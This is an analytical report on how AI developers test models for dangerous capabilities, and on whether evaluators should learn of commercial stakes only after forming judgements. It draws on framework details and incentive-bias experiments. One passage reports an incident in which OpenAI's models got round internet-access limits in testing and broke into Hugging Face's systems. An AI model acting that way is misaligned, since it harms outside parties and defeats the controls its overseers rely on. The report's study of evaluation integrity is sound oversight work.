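# Disclosure Timing and Evaluator Independence in AI Developers' Dangerous-Capability Testing

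## Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and what the testers know

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests on their own models during development and before release. Each has published a safety framework describing which capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since added their own requirements, and OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit them.

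Internal evaluators do much of the testing. They are employees of the developer who design, run, score or interpret the tests, and they usually know how a bad result would harm their employer. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer who do the same work.

### What a capability threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer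 a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI went ahead with the release under stronger safeguards.

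Crossing a threshold binds Anthropic less tightly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, pairs each threshold with the company's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It does promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads every competitor but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors at that capability level can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs.

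A favourable result is a finding that lets the developer proceed, usually that the model is below a threshold. An unfavourable one seldom ends a project, but it costs time, staff and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. (The breach was an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.)

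### From the task to the release decision

Evaluators cannot test a model by letting it help with a real attack, so they start by designing substitute tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated network. They decide how closely these tasks resemble the real danger.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look safe. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities to be low. OpenAI went much further before it released gpt-oss, a pair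 of models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company's staff deliberately trained gpt-oss towards harmful uses, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

Evaluators then score what the model produced and interpret the score. If a model answers 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, for example, someone must still decide whether that amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests it had specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained in its changelog that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A drawback of this flexibility became apparent in February 2026,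 when Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The last step is deciding whether to release, restrict or hold back the model, and the people who decide are mostly senior to those who ran the tests.

### Who tests and who decides

At OpenAI, staff develop or adopt the tests, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, Constantin reported, though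 it still applied the Critical threshold to Astra two weeks later. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but the post does not specify how often that happens.

Anthropic's process is similar. Its subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release.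 The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't firmly require outside testing, because each leaves the company to judge what is appropriate or feasible. According to the wording quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has external parties carry out evaluations "as appropriate", OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate".

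Anthropic commits to outside review of a Risk Report when the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers receive the report within a week of it going to the board, which normally means after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but this condition does not apply to the employees who write the report.

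Outsiders can also review a developer's tests without running their own. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results because repeating the training would have taken too many resources. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", given the results of this practice in other industries.

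### What the evaluators stand to gain or lose

Commercial stakes are what the developer or the evaluator stands to gain or lose from the test result. They have two layers, and it is important to distinguish them.

An in-house evaluator's salary, any shares, and the survival of the company are at stake whichever model is being tested. These stakes have grown. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 valued it at roughly $1.7 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. The article also reported that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried that public ownership would add to the pressure to stay ahead. Before the listing, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's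 chief executive gives a more favourable account of the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that it has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also calls the competitive race to the bottom "very real".

Test-specific stakes, such as a launch date, a customer's contract or a quarterly target, depend on the result of one test. An evaluator may not know about them until a colleague in sales mentions that a large customer is waiting for the model. They are the only layer of stakes that a company can easily keep from evaluators until the test is finished, since employees already know things like their own salaries.

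Disclosure timing means whether the evaluator learns of the commercial stakes before or after forming a judgement. It is separate from disclosing conflicts of interest to the public, which Brundage and colleagues recommend when they call for auditors to reveal their financial relationships. Public disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not change what the evaluator knew while writing it. A company could publish every contract that depended on a test and still have told its evaluators about all of them on the first day.

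### The argument for telling evaluators late

The case for changing the timing has four premises.

1. People who learn of an incentive before judging favour it more than people who learn of it after.
2. This needs room for interpretation, and capability tests leave such room.
3. It holds for trained professionals in their own work.
4. Developers can keep their evaluators from the stakes until the evaluators have recorded a judgement.

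Therefore, delaying the information would make the evaluators' reports less biased.

The evidence for the first premise comes from experiments on financial advice, where the difference between the two groups is called the order effect. The other three premises apply this result to an AI company, and the conclusion needs all of them. If a test produced a number that everyone would read the same way, an incentive could do little to bias the reading. Training might make specialists less susceptible to bias than the people in the experiments, or it might make them quicker to find respectable reasons for the convenient answer. And if everyone at the company already knows the launch date, the company can no longer delay telling its testers.

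The fourth premise also depends on whose judgement is at issue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve release decisions and review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, so the officer has to know the stakes. Delaying disclosure could at most keep the stakes from the specialists who run the tests and draft the assessment, so that the officer receives a judgement they formed without knowing about the contracts.

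Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the report would be less biased. It could still be wrong, because an evaluator who knows nothing about the launch can choose a poor task or draw out too little of what the model can do.

### The argument for telling them everything

The opposing view is that evaluators need the full context, and that keeping facts from them harms the test more than bias does. How dangerous a model is depends on who will use it, with what tools and behind what safeguards, and contracts and launch plans often contain those facts. If a customer intends to connect the model to laboratory equipment, the evaluators should test it with laboratory equipment. The launch date determines how much time evaluators have for elicitation, and they cannot plan for a deadline or object to it if they do not know it. Anthropic found that a three-month testing cycle pushed its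 teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, and it once finished an evaluation three days late to improve the elicitation.

Advocates of outside scrutiny also ask for more information. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access inside the developer, to see whatever employees in comparable roles see, and to receive anything else they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. They argue that more context makes it easier to follow up an unexpected finding. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said that access to its code, data and researchers gives assessors the "evidence and context" to uncover failures it had not anticipated. An evaluator who must not see commercial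 information will find it harder to move freely through a company's documents and meetings, though neither Charnock and colleagues nor OpenAI was writing about sales contracts.

On this view, one better answer to bias is to decide before testing which tasks to use, how much elicitation to do, and what score counts as crossing a threshold. An evaluator with no discretion has no judgments to slant, whatever they know about the launch. Anthropic's early policy contained rules of this kind, including a set share of computing power for elicitation, but the company dropped them because new research could make specific methods obsolete. That experience is evidence against rigid rules in a fast-moving field, though a developer could still set new rules before each test.

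The other approach is to have people the developer does not employ do the testing. A fully independent evaluator does not rely on the developer for money, employment or access, and is free to choose its methods and publish its findings. Independence can remove an evaluator's ongoing stake in the developer, which delaying disclosure cannot do. Amodei now proposes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators as principles for legislation, which would no longer leave the choice to each company.

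The two views conflict only over information that is both commercial and technical. An evaluator can know that a customer will connect the model to laboratory equipment without knowing that the contract is worth a billion dollars. It is less clear whether a company can separate technical details from commercial ones in practice, when a launch is approaching and staff talk to one another.

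## Experiments that vary when advisors learn of their incentive

The main evidence for the order effect comes from three experiments, one on a mock lawsuit and two on paid advice. In each, the researchers gave everyone the same kind of evidence and varied when participants learned which answer would benefit them.

### A mock lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate over a road accident. One person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the car driver being sued. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in detail in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

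Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knew that the other had read them. They also knew that a Texas judge had ruled on the same material, but not how much the judge had awarded. Each wrote down the settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair and their best guess at the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

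They then had 30 minutes to reach a settlement. The driver started with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. Both sides submitted a bid every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees, or 50 cents. If a pair never agreed, the driver paid the judge's award of $30,560 and each side paid $25,000 in fees, which left the motorcyclist with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44. If they had settled at the judge's figure immediately, the motorcyclist would have had $3.06 and the driver $6.94.

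The researchers varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they opened the case file. Others read the file and wrote down both figures before finding out, so they could not favour their own side. The researchers wanted to know whether pairs in this second group would still find it easier to agree once both people knew their sides and had money to win.

Pairs who learned their roles later did find it easier to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes this 1995 result as showing that self-serving bias causes negotiations to fail. Earlier experiments had found only that pairs whose predictions of the award were further apart settled less often. That correlation could appear even if the bias had no effect, because stubborn people might both make bold predictions and bargain hard. The 1995 experiment changed when people learned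 their roles, which altered the bias without selecting different people. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter after controlling for the two sides' differing perceptions, which suggests that it worked by changing what people believed.

A later experiment with the same case suggests how large the bias can be. Babcock and colleagues recruited 98 business students, all of whom knew their side from the start. In the 26 pairs that negotiated as usual, the motorcyclist's guess at the award was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each person first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average difference in those pairs was $4,676, and 4 per cent failed to settle.

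Listing weaknesses is an alternative to late disclosure that doesn't require anyone to keep a secret. Simply warning people about the bias does not seem to be enough. In earlier research by Babcock and colleagues, a warning reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. Warned participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

Someone who tests a model for dangerous capabilities is supposed to give others an honest assessment. The experiments on paid advice come closer to that position than the bargaining experiments do, since bargainers are openly trying to win.

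### A $1 commission for recommending a lottery

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked advisors to recommend one of two investments, both lotteries, to a client. Advisors in two of the groups could earn a $1 commission by recommending a particular lottery. The Before group learned which lottery carried the commission before evaluating the two, and the After group learned this afterwards. A Control group was offered no commission, so its choices indicate how often advisors would have recommended the same lottery on its merits.

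The team used three versions of the choice, which differed in how easily an advisor could justify the paid option:

- In RiskReturn, one lottery had a higher expected return but also more risk. An advisor could reasonably recommend either, depending on how much risk a client would want.
- In Dominance, one lottery was better than the other regardless of the client's attitude to risk, though an advisor had to compare them with some care to see it. The commission was for the worse one.
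- In ObviousDominance, the commission was again for the worse lottery, and the difference in quality was plain.

The table shows the percentage of advisors in each group who recommended the paid lottery. The last column shows the order effect in percentage points.

| Version | Control | Before | After | Before minus After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskReturn | 30.6 | 61.2 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| Dominance | 13.3 | 53.0 | 24.7 | 28.3 |
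| ObviousDominance | 16.0 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 1.1 |

In RiskReturn, telling advisors about their commission late removed nearly all of the bias. The commission doubled the share of advisors recommending the lottery that earned it when they knew about it first, but raised that share by only about 2 percentage points when they learned of it afterwards.

The Dominance result is more surprising because the advisors had a right answer to find. More than half of the Before group still recommended the worse lottery, compared with only 13.3 per cent of the Control group. The order effect was as large as in RiskReturn. An incentive can therefore influence judgement even when a test has a correct answer, if finding that answer takes some work. Late disclosure also removed a smaller share of the bias than in RiskReturn. The After group remained 11 points above Control, more than a quarter of the Before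 group's bias.

In ObviousDominance, the timing gap disappeared, but the commission still had an effect. About 30 per cent of advisors in both groups recommended the paid lottery, nearly twice the share in Control. Most of the extra advisors probably knew that the lottery was worse and recommended it to earn the dollar, rather than having convinced themselves it was better. Changing when such advisors learn of their incentive does nothing, because they already know their advice is bad.

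These results support part of the second premise, that the order effect requires room for interpretation. They also suggest that late disclosure can only help so much, even when there is plenty of room for interpretation, because some advisors will recommend the option that pays them more whatever they believe.

### What advisors believed and what they recommended

Late disclosure had a smaller effect when the team repeated the experiment online. In RiskReturn, 86 per cent of the Before group recommended the paid lottery, against 75 per cent of the After group, a gap of 11 points compared with 28.5 in the first experiment.

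The groups' beliefs about the lotteries differed far more. The figure in favour of the paid lottery was 75.2 per cent in the Before group and 31.4 per cent in the After group, a difference of almost 44 percentage points. Advisors in the Before group mostly believed in what they recommended, whereas many in the After group must have recommended a lottery they did not think was better.

Late disclosure thus protected advisors' beliefs much better than their recommendations. Suppose a company tests its own model, and an evaluator concludes that the model could help a novice build a weapon, then learns that a large customer is waiting, and only then writes a recommendation. The online result suggests that the recommendation could be almost as favourable as if the evaluator had known about the customer all along. To benefit from the delay, the company would need to collect the evaluator's conclusion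 before revealing the customer.

An evaluator who privately disagrees with their own recommendation is still of some value, because a colleague can ask what they really think and an investigator can compare their notes with their report. But an evaluator who learned of the customer at the outset and came to believe the convenient answer has no contrary opinion to reveal.

### A single clue about quality

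*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) uses a task in which the advisor gets one piece of imperfect evidence. This is somewhat closer to testing a model, where the evaluator also has to infer a hidden property from limited observations. In the NoChoice experiment, which had 299 participants, advisors could not choose the order in which they received information, though they could in other experiments in the paper. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia recruited the NoChoice advisors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

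Each advisor recommended product A or product B to a client. Each product was an urn of five balls, some worth $2 and the rest worthless, and the client would receive the value of one ball drawn from the chosen urn. Product A had three $2 balls, so it paid $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be high quality, with four $2 balls and an average payment of $1.60, or low quality, with two $2 balls and an average of $0.80. Without further information, B was therefore also worth $1.20 on average, so an advisor had no reason to prefer either product for the client.

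The advisor then saw one ball drawn at random from B. How much this should change the recommendation follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

- If the ball was worth $2, the chance that B was of high quality rose from 1/2 to 2/3, because a high-quality urn produces such a ball 80 per cent of the time and a low-quality urn 40 per cent. The average value of B rose to about $1.33, so B was better for the client.
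- If the ball was worth nothing, the chance of high quality fell to 1/4. The average value of B fell to $1.00, so A was better.

The advisor was also offered a 15-cent commission for recommending one of the products. This created a conflict of interest when the commission was for A and the ball was worth $2, or when the commission was for B and the ball was worth nothing. Following the commission then cost the client about 13 cents on average in the first situation and 20 cents in the second. These losses are close to the advisor's gain, so both the temptation and the harm were modest.

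About half of the advisors learned which product carried the commission before seeing the ball. The rest saw the ball first and learned of the commission on the screen where they made their recommendation. Everyone saw the commission on that screen, so the advisors who learned of it early saw it twice. The repetition may have made the commission more prominent, which slightly complicates attributing the whole difference to the order.

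Among the 213 advisors with a conflict of interest, 79 per cent recommended the paid product if they had learned of the commission first, and 62 per cent if they had seen the ball first. The difference of 17 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but imprecisely estimated. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, is roughly 5 to 29 points, which includes both the 11 points that Gneezy and colleagues found online and their original 28.5.

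For the other 86 advisors, the commission and the evidence favoured the same product. Of those who learned of the commission first, 89 per cent recommended the paid product, compared with 86 per cent of those who saw the ball first, a difference well within chance. If seeing a commission early simply made advisors more likely to pick the product that carried it, the order should have mattered here too, although there was less room for an increase because nearly everyone already recommended the paid product.

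Even in the late group, most advisors with a conflict recommended the product that was worse for the client. It is uncertain how many did so because of the commission, since NoChoice had no group without a commission. Some advisors may have misread the evidence, and some seemed to prefer product A itself, as 16 per cent recommended it even when both the ball and the commission favoured B. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found a similar order effect whichever product carried the commission, so the preference for A does not explain that effect.

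In a further wave, they presented the commission and the ball on the same screen. Advisors behaved much like those who had learned of the commission first. Advisors therefore have to take in the evidence before they learn of the incentive. This result suggests that a meeting at an AI company that covered both the test results and the launch plan would count as early disclosure.

Advisors in NoChoice assessed the ball only in their heads before the commission appeared, whereas the 1995 bargainers wrote down two figures before they learned their roles. A later incentive might sway a written judgement less than a mental one, because changing a written judgement takes a visible act. Neither experiment compared the two, so this is a guess.

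### Small sums, brief tasks and hidden directions

The most obvious objection is that a commission of 15 cents or $1 is a poor stand-in for a launch worth billions of dollars, or for company shares that an evaluator hopes to sell. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested part of this objection by raising the stakes tenfold for 275 advisors and a hundredfold for 110, which brought the commission to $15. They found no significant change in the order effect. But advisors in that experiment could state which order they preferred, so it is not a direct test of NoChoice. The hundredfold group was also small enough that they could have missed a moderate change, and $15 is still small compared with a salary.

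Larger stakes could increase or reduce bias. They make the convenient answer more attractive, but they also make people more careful. Advisors who stand to gain a great deal may also stop deceiving themselves and knowingly give the answer that pays them. The incentive would then do more damage, and late disclosure would do less to prevent it, as in ObviousDominance.

The advice tasks were also short and anonymous. NoChoice advisors made a single commission-bearing recommendation, in a study lasting five to seven minutes, to a client they would never meet. Clients knew nothing about the products beyond the advice, and 84 per cent of clients across the experiments followed it. Advisors could not learn from a bad recommendation and had no reputation to lose. A capability evaluator may work on a model for weeks, explain the result to colleagues who can check it, and test the next model a few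 months later. These conditions might reduce bias by exposing mistakes, or increase it because the evaluator has weeks to hear about the launch and works with colleagues who want it to go ahead.

In all three experiments, people in the late group did not know which answer would benefit them. The bargainers did not know whether a high award would be good or bad for them, and the advisors did not know which lottery or product carried the commission. This is another limit on applying the findings to internal evaluators, who always know that a favourable result helps their employer.

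A company can delay disclosing only the stakes specific to a test. None of these researchers tested whether people judge more honestly when they know which answer pays but learn only later how much it pays. This is the most important gap between the experiments and the proposal to tell AI evaluators late. The order effect might be smaller for evaluators who already have a reason to lean towards the favourable result, but it might still be substantial if a vague interest in the company's success influences people less than a named customer and a deadline.

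### Who has repeated the experiments

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia co-wrote *Bribing the Self* with two others, so their 2023 result does not independently confirm the 2020 result. They did preregister all their Amazon Mechanical Turk experiments, which limits the scope for choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Their main analyses exclude inattentive advisors and those who gave inconsistent answers in a separate task, but the results were similar when they included these advisors.

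A different group of researchers ran the bargaining experiment, so it provides separate support for the general idea, though its subject is further from advice. Autor also questions how far the bargaining research applies outside the laboratory, because the participants were inexperienced, the stakes were low, and people may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) reports a laboratory replication of the 1995 experiment and is worth consulting for anyone who relies heavily on the original result.

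Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), at National Taiwan University, plan an independent laboratory replication of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advice experiments under the same main title, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* They registered it in April 2026, list it as "in development", and expect to finish in February 2027. The registration contains no results.

Their plan addresses several of the weaknesses described above. Each advisor will play ten rounds in which the commission comes first and ten in which the evidence comes first, and half the sessions will start with each order. After every round, advisors and clients will learn the product's true quality, the commission, the recommendation and what the client received, and then switch partners. If the order effect is a beginner's error that people correct once they see its consequences, it should shrink over the rounds.

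Lai and colleagues will also tell the clients how the game works, including the chance that a commission conflicts with their interests. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's clients knew none of this. Advisors might become more careful when the client is better informed, or they might equally feel freer to follow the commission because the client has been warned.

Lai and colleagues will also set the commission independently of quality. In the original design, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia had the commission favour B whenever B was of low quality, and A whenever B was of high quality. This gave 70 per cent of advisors a conflict of interest, which made the experiment more efficient. The advisors did not know about the link and could not discover it in a single round. Over many rounds with feedback, advisors could discover it and use the commission as a clue to quality.

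The planned sample is at least 300 people, or 150 advisor-client pairs. According to the team's simulations, which assume the effect is as large as in the original data, 127 pairs are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the order effect. First published estimates are often too high, and if the true effect is smaller, the chance of detecting it is lower. The team says that the sample is too small for its hypotheses about advisors who choose the order, and that it does not expect to replicate the earlier findings about them.

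A positive result would be strong evidence for the order effect, because the effect would have appeared despite repetition, feedback, informed clients and a new team. With so many changes made at once, a negative result would not show whether the original finding was wrong or whether the effect disappears with experience or when clients know about the commission.

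## Why the order matters, and who prefers which order

The order effect has two main explanations. One is self-deception, in which people come to believe what it benefits them to believe. The other is attention, because people take in more of whatever they learn first. Both can be true at once, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia combine them in a single model. The distinction matters to a company because self-deception requires a motive, whereas inattention can affect an evaluator who has no wish to slant the results.

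### Protecting an honest self-image

Gneezy and colleagues favour self-deception as the explanation. On their account, advisors want the commission but also want to feel honest. Those who know about the commission while they compare the lotteries can have both, because they can give more weight to whatever supports the lottery that pays it. If that is the riskier lottery, they can decide that most clients would welcome some risk. Advisors who have already made an honest comparison find this harder, since taking the commission now means giving advice they know is bad.

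This would explain why timing made no difference in ObviousDominance, where the lottery that carried the commission was plainly worse. Advisors could not reinterpret that, so learning of the commission early gave them no advantage. Gneezy and colleagues also consider three rival explanations, and ObviousDominance is stronger evidence against some than others.

ObviousDominance is evidence against the explanation that advisors in the After group simply disliked changing their minds. Those advisors could see which lottery was better before they heard about the commission, so a reluctance to change should have made them recommend the lottery that paid it less often than the Before group did. The two groups recommended it almost equally often. This might be because people feel little attachment to a judgement that took no effort, but in the online experiment many advisors also went against one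 that had taken some effort.

Another possibility is that advisors in the Before group skipped the evaluation because they already knew which lottery they were paid to recommend. If they had ignored the lotteries, they would have recommended the paid one as often in ObviousDominance as in Dominance. They recommended it far less often in ObviousDominance, so many of them must have looked. They may still have only glanced at the lotteries, because a glance was enough to find the right answer in ObviousDominance, whereas Dominance required a careful comparison.

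Advisors may also have read the commission as a sign of quality, perhaps assuming that the researchers had attached it to the better lottery. ObviousDominance is only weak evidence against this, because advisors don't need a hint when the better lottery is obvious. The After group in RiskReturn is stronger evidence, because those advisors learned of the commission before making their recommendations and could have used the same hint, yet it hardly changed what they recommended. The explanation would therefore hold only if people rely on a hint when it comes before the evidence but not when it comes after.

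Late disclosure should help against both self-deception and skipped evaluation, because the evaluator examines the evidence before knowing which answer benefits them. A company can therefore try late disclosure without first determining which problem it has.

### Attention to whatever comes first

The attention explanation draws on older psychological research on first impressions, which found that early information often shapes a judgement more than late information. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia acknowledge that other studies found the most recent information counts most. Early information mattered more in the brief advice experiments, but an evaluator who hears about a contract the day before writing a report might have the contract freshest in mind.

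Some advisors described the effect themselves. One wrote that seeing the commission first "might make me pay less attention to what I was learning".

Inattention should weaken an advisor's response to all evidence, while self-deception should weaken the response only to unwelcome evidence. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked advisors how likely it was that product B was of low quality, and measured how far the ball drawn from B had moved them from even odds. On their scale, 1 is the full response required by Bayes' rule and 0 is no response. Among advisors who saw the information in the order they had asked for, the average response was 0.38 when the ball favoured the paid product and 0.31 when it did not. These advisors therefore underreacted to both kinds of evidence, and did so somewhat more when it was unwelcome.

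The next table splits these advisors by the order they chose and received.

| Response to the evidence | Commission first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the paid product | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Evidence for the paid product | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Advisors who saw the commission first responded less to both kinds of evidence, which is consistent with inattention. There is little sign that they discounted unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call their support for this idea suggestive but weak. These advisors had also chosen to see the commission first, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of people who make that choice.

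The differences in belief are small. A worthless ball should raise the probability that B is of low quality from 50 to 75 per cent. An advisor with a response of 0.27 would raise it to about 57 per cent, and one with a response of 0.35 to about 59. That two-point difference cannot easily explain the gap of nearly 20 percentage points between the two groups' recommendations. Some advisors probably just took the commission. A minority may have changed their beliefs about B a great deal, and advisors may also have adjusted beliefs that nobody measured, such as whether taking the commission was acceptable.

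### A model of an advisor with two selves

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia adapt a model of self-deception by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. It divides the advisor into an earlier self, who receives the evidence, and a later self, who makes the recommendation. Each self has a moral cost, which is the amount of money that would just make up for knowingly giving bad advice. The model draws the two costs separately at random between zero and a maximum, M, because people's scruples can change once they face temptation. An advisor is selfish if the earlier self's moral cost is lower than the incentive, ι.

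The model then works as follows:

1. The evidence conflicts with the incentive with probability φ. Otherwise it supports the paid product.
2. The advisor takes in the evidence with probability λ. This probability is higher when the evidence comes first.
3. If the advisor takes in conflicting evidence, a selfish earlier self may suppress it, with probability p, and carry on as if it had never appeared. An earlier self with a high moral cost never does this.
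4. The later self either remembers the evidence or remembers nothing, and then makes the recommendation.

A later self who remembers a conflict recommends the paid product only if their moral cost is no higher than the incentive. One who remembers no evidence has to estimate the probability that it conflicted with the incentive. Bayes' rule gives this belief, r:

r = (λpφ + (1 − λ)φ) / (λpφ + (1 − λ))

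The numerator is the probability that the evidence conflicted and the advisor suppressed it or missed it. The denominator is the probability of remembering nothing for any reason. The later self multiplies their moral cost by r, and recommends the paid product if the result is no higher than the incentive.

Suppression has a limit because the later self knows that it happens. The more often the earlier self suppresses evidence, the more suspicious a blank memory becomes, and eventually the most scrupulous later selves would refuse to recommend the paid product. A selfish earlier self suppresses as often as possible without reaching that point:

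p = (1 − λ)(ι − φM) / (λφ(M − ι)), or 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

The following example is for a selfish advisor with an incentive of 0.6, a maximum moral cost of 1 and a prior chance of conflict of 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from the experiments.

| | Evidence first | Incentive first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking in the evidence (λ) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of suppressing conflicting evidence (p) | 0.125 | 0.75 |
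| Belief in a conflict when nothing is remembered (r) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paid product recommended in conflicts | 72% | 96% |

When the evidence comes first, the later self remembers 70 per cent of conflicts (0.8 × 0.875). In 60 per cent of those, its moral cost is low enough that it takes the commission anyway, which contributes 42 percentage points. In the other 30 per cent of conflicts, it remembers nothing and always recommends the paid product, so it recommends that product in 72 per cent of conflicts overall. When the incentive comes first, the later self remembers only 10 per cent of conflicts, and the same calculation gives 6 plus 90, or 96 per cent.

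The belief r is 0.6 in both columns because the earlier self suppresses up to the same limit, but the columns differ in how much suppression it takes to reach that limit. An advisor who often misses evidence through inattention has many blank memories, so a conflict suppressed through self-deception stands out less among them.

The order also matters for an advisor who never suppresses anything. Setting p to zero in the same example gives 68 per cent with the evidence first and 84 per cent with the incentive first. Such an advisor misses more of the evidence when the incentive comes first, and may later become less scrupulous. In this example, inattention alone produces a 16-point gap and suppression adds another 8 points. If the model is roughly right, a company cannot avoid the order effect by hiring only conscientious evaluators.

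In the example, every advisor recommends the paid product in either order when the evidence supports it. This agrees with the NoChoice result for advisors without a conflict of interest.

Larger incentives weaken the case for late disclosure in this model. With an incentive of 0.8 and everything else unchanged, a selfish advisor recommends the paid product in 96 per cent of conflicts when the evidence comes first and in all of them when the incentive comes first. The gap falls from 24 percentage points to 4 because most later selves now take the commission even when they remember the conflict. Once the incentive reaches the maximum moral cost, the order makes no difference. The small experiments with tenfold and hundredfold stakes did not find such a decline.

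If internal evaluators' general interest in a favourable result already distracts them from the evidence, hiding one contract from them might not make them more attentive. Disclosing the contract late would then help only to the extent that knowing about it would distract them further or give them a stronger motive to suppress what they find.

### Advisors who choose their own order

The model predicts that advisors who understand how the order affects them will prefer to see the incentive first if they are selfish and the evidence first if they are scrupulous. Advisors who don't understand this should be indifferent and unwilling to pay for either order. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested these predictions in their Choice experiments by asking advisors which order they preferred, with the same products and commission as in NoChoice.

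When the choice was free, 45 per cent of 712 professionals wanted to see the commission first, compared with 55 per cent of 2,574 people in the general online sample. The professionals said they worked in finance, insurance or legal services, but the researchers could not verify this.

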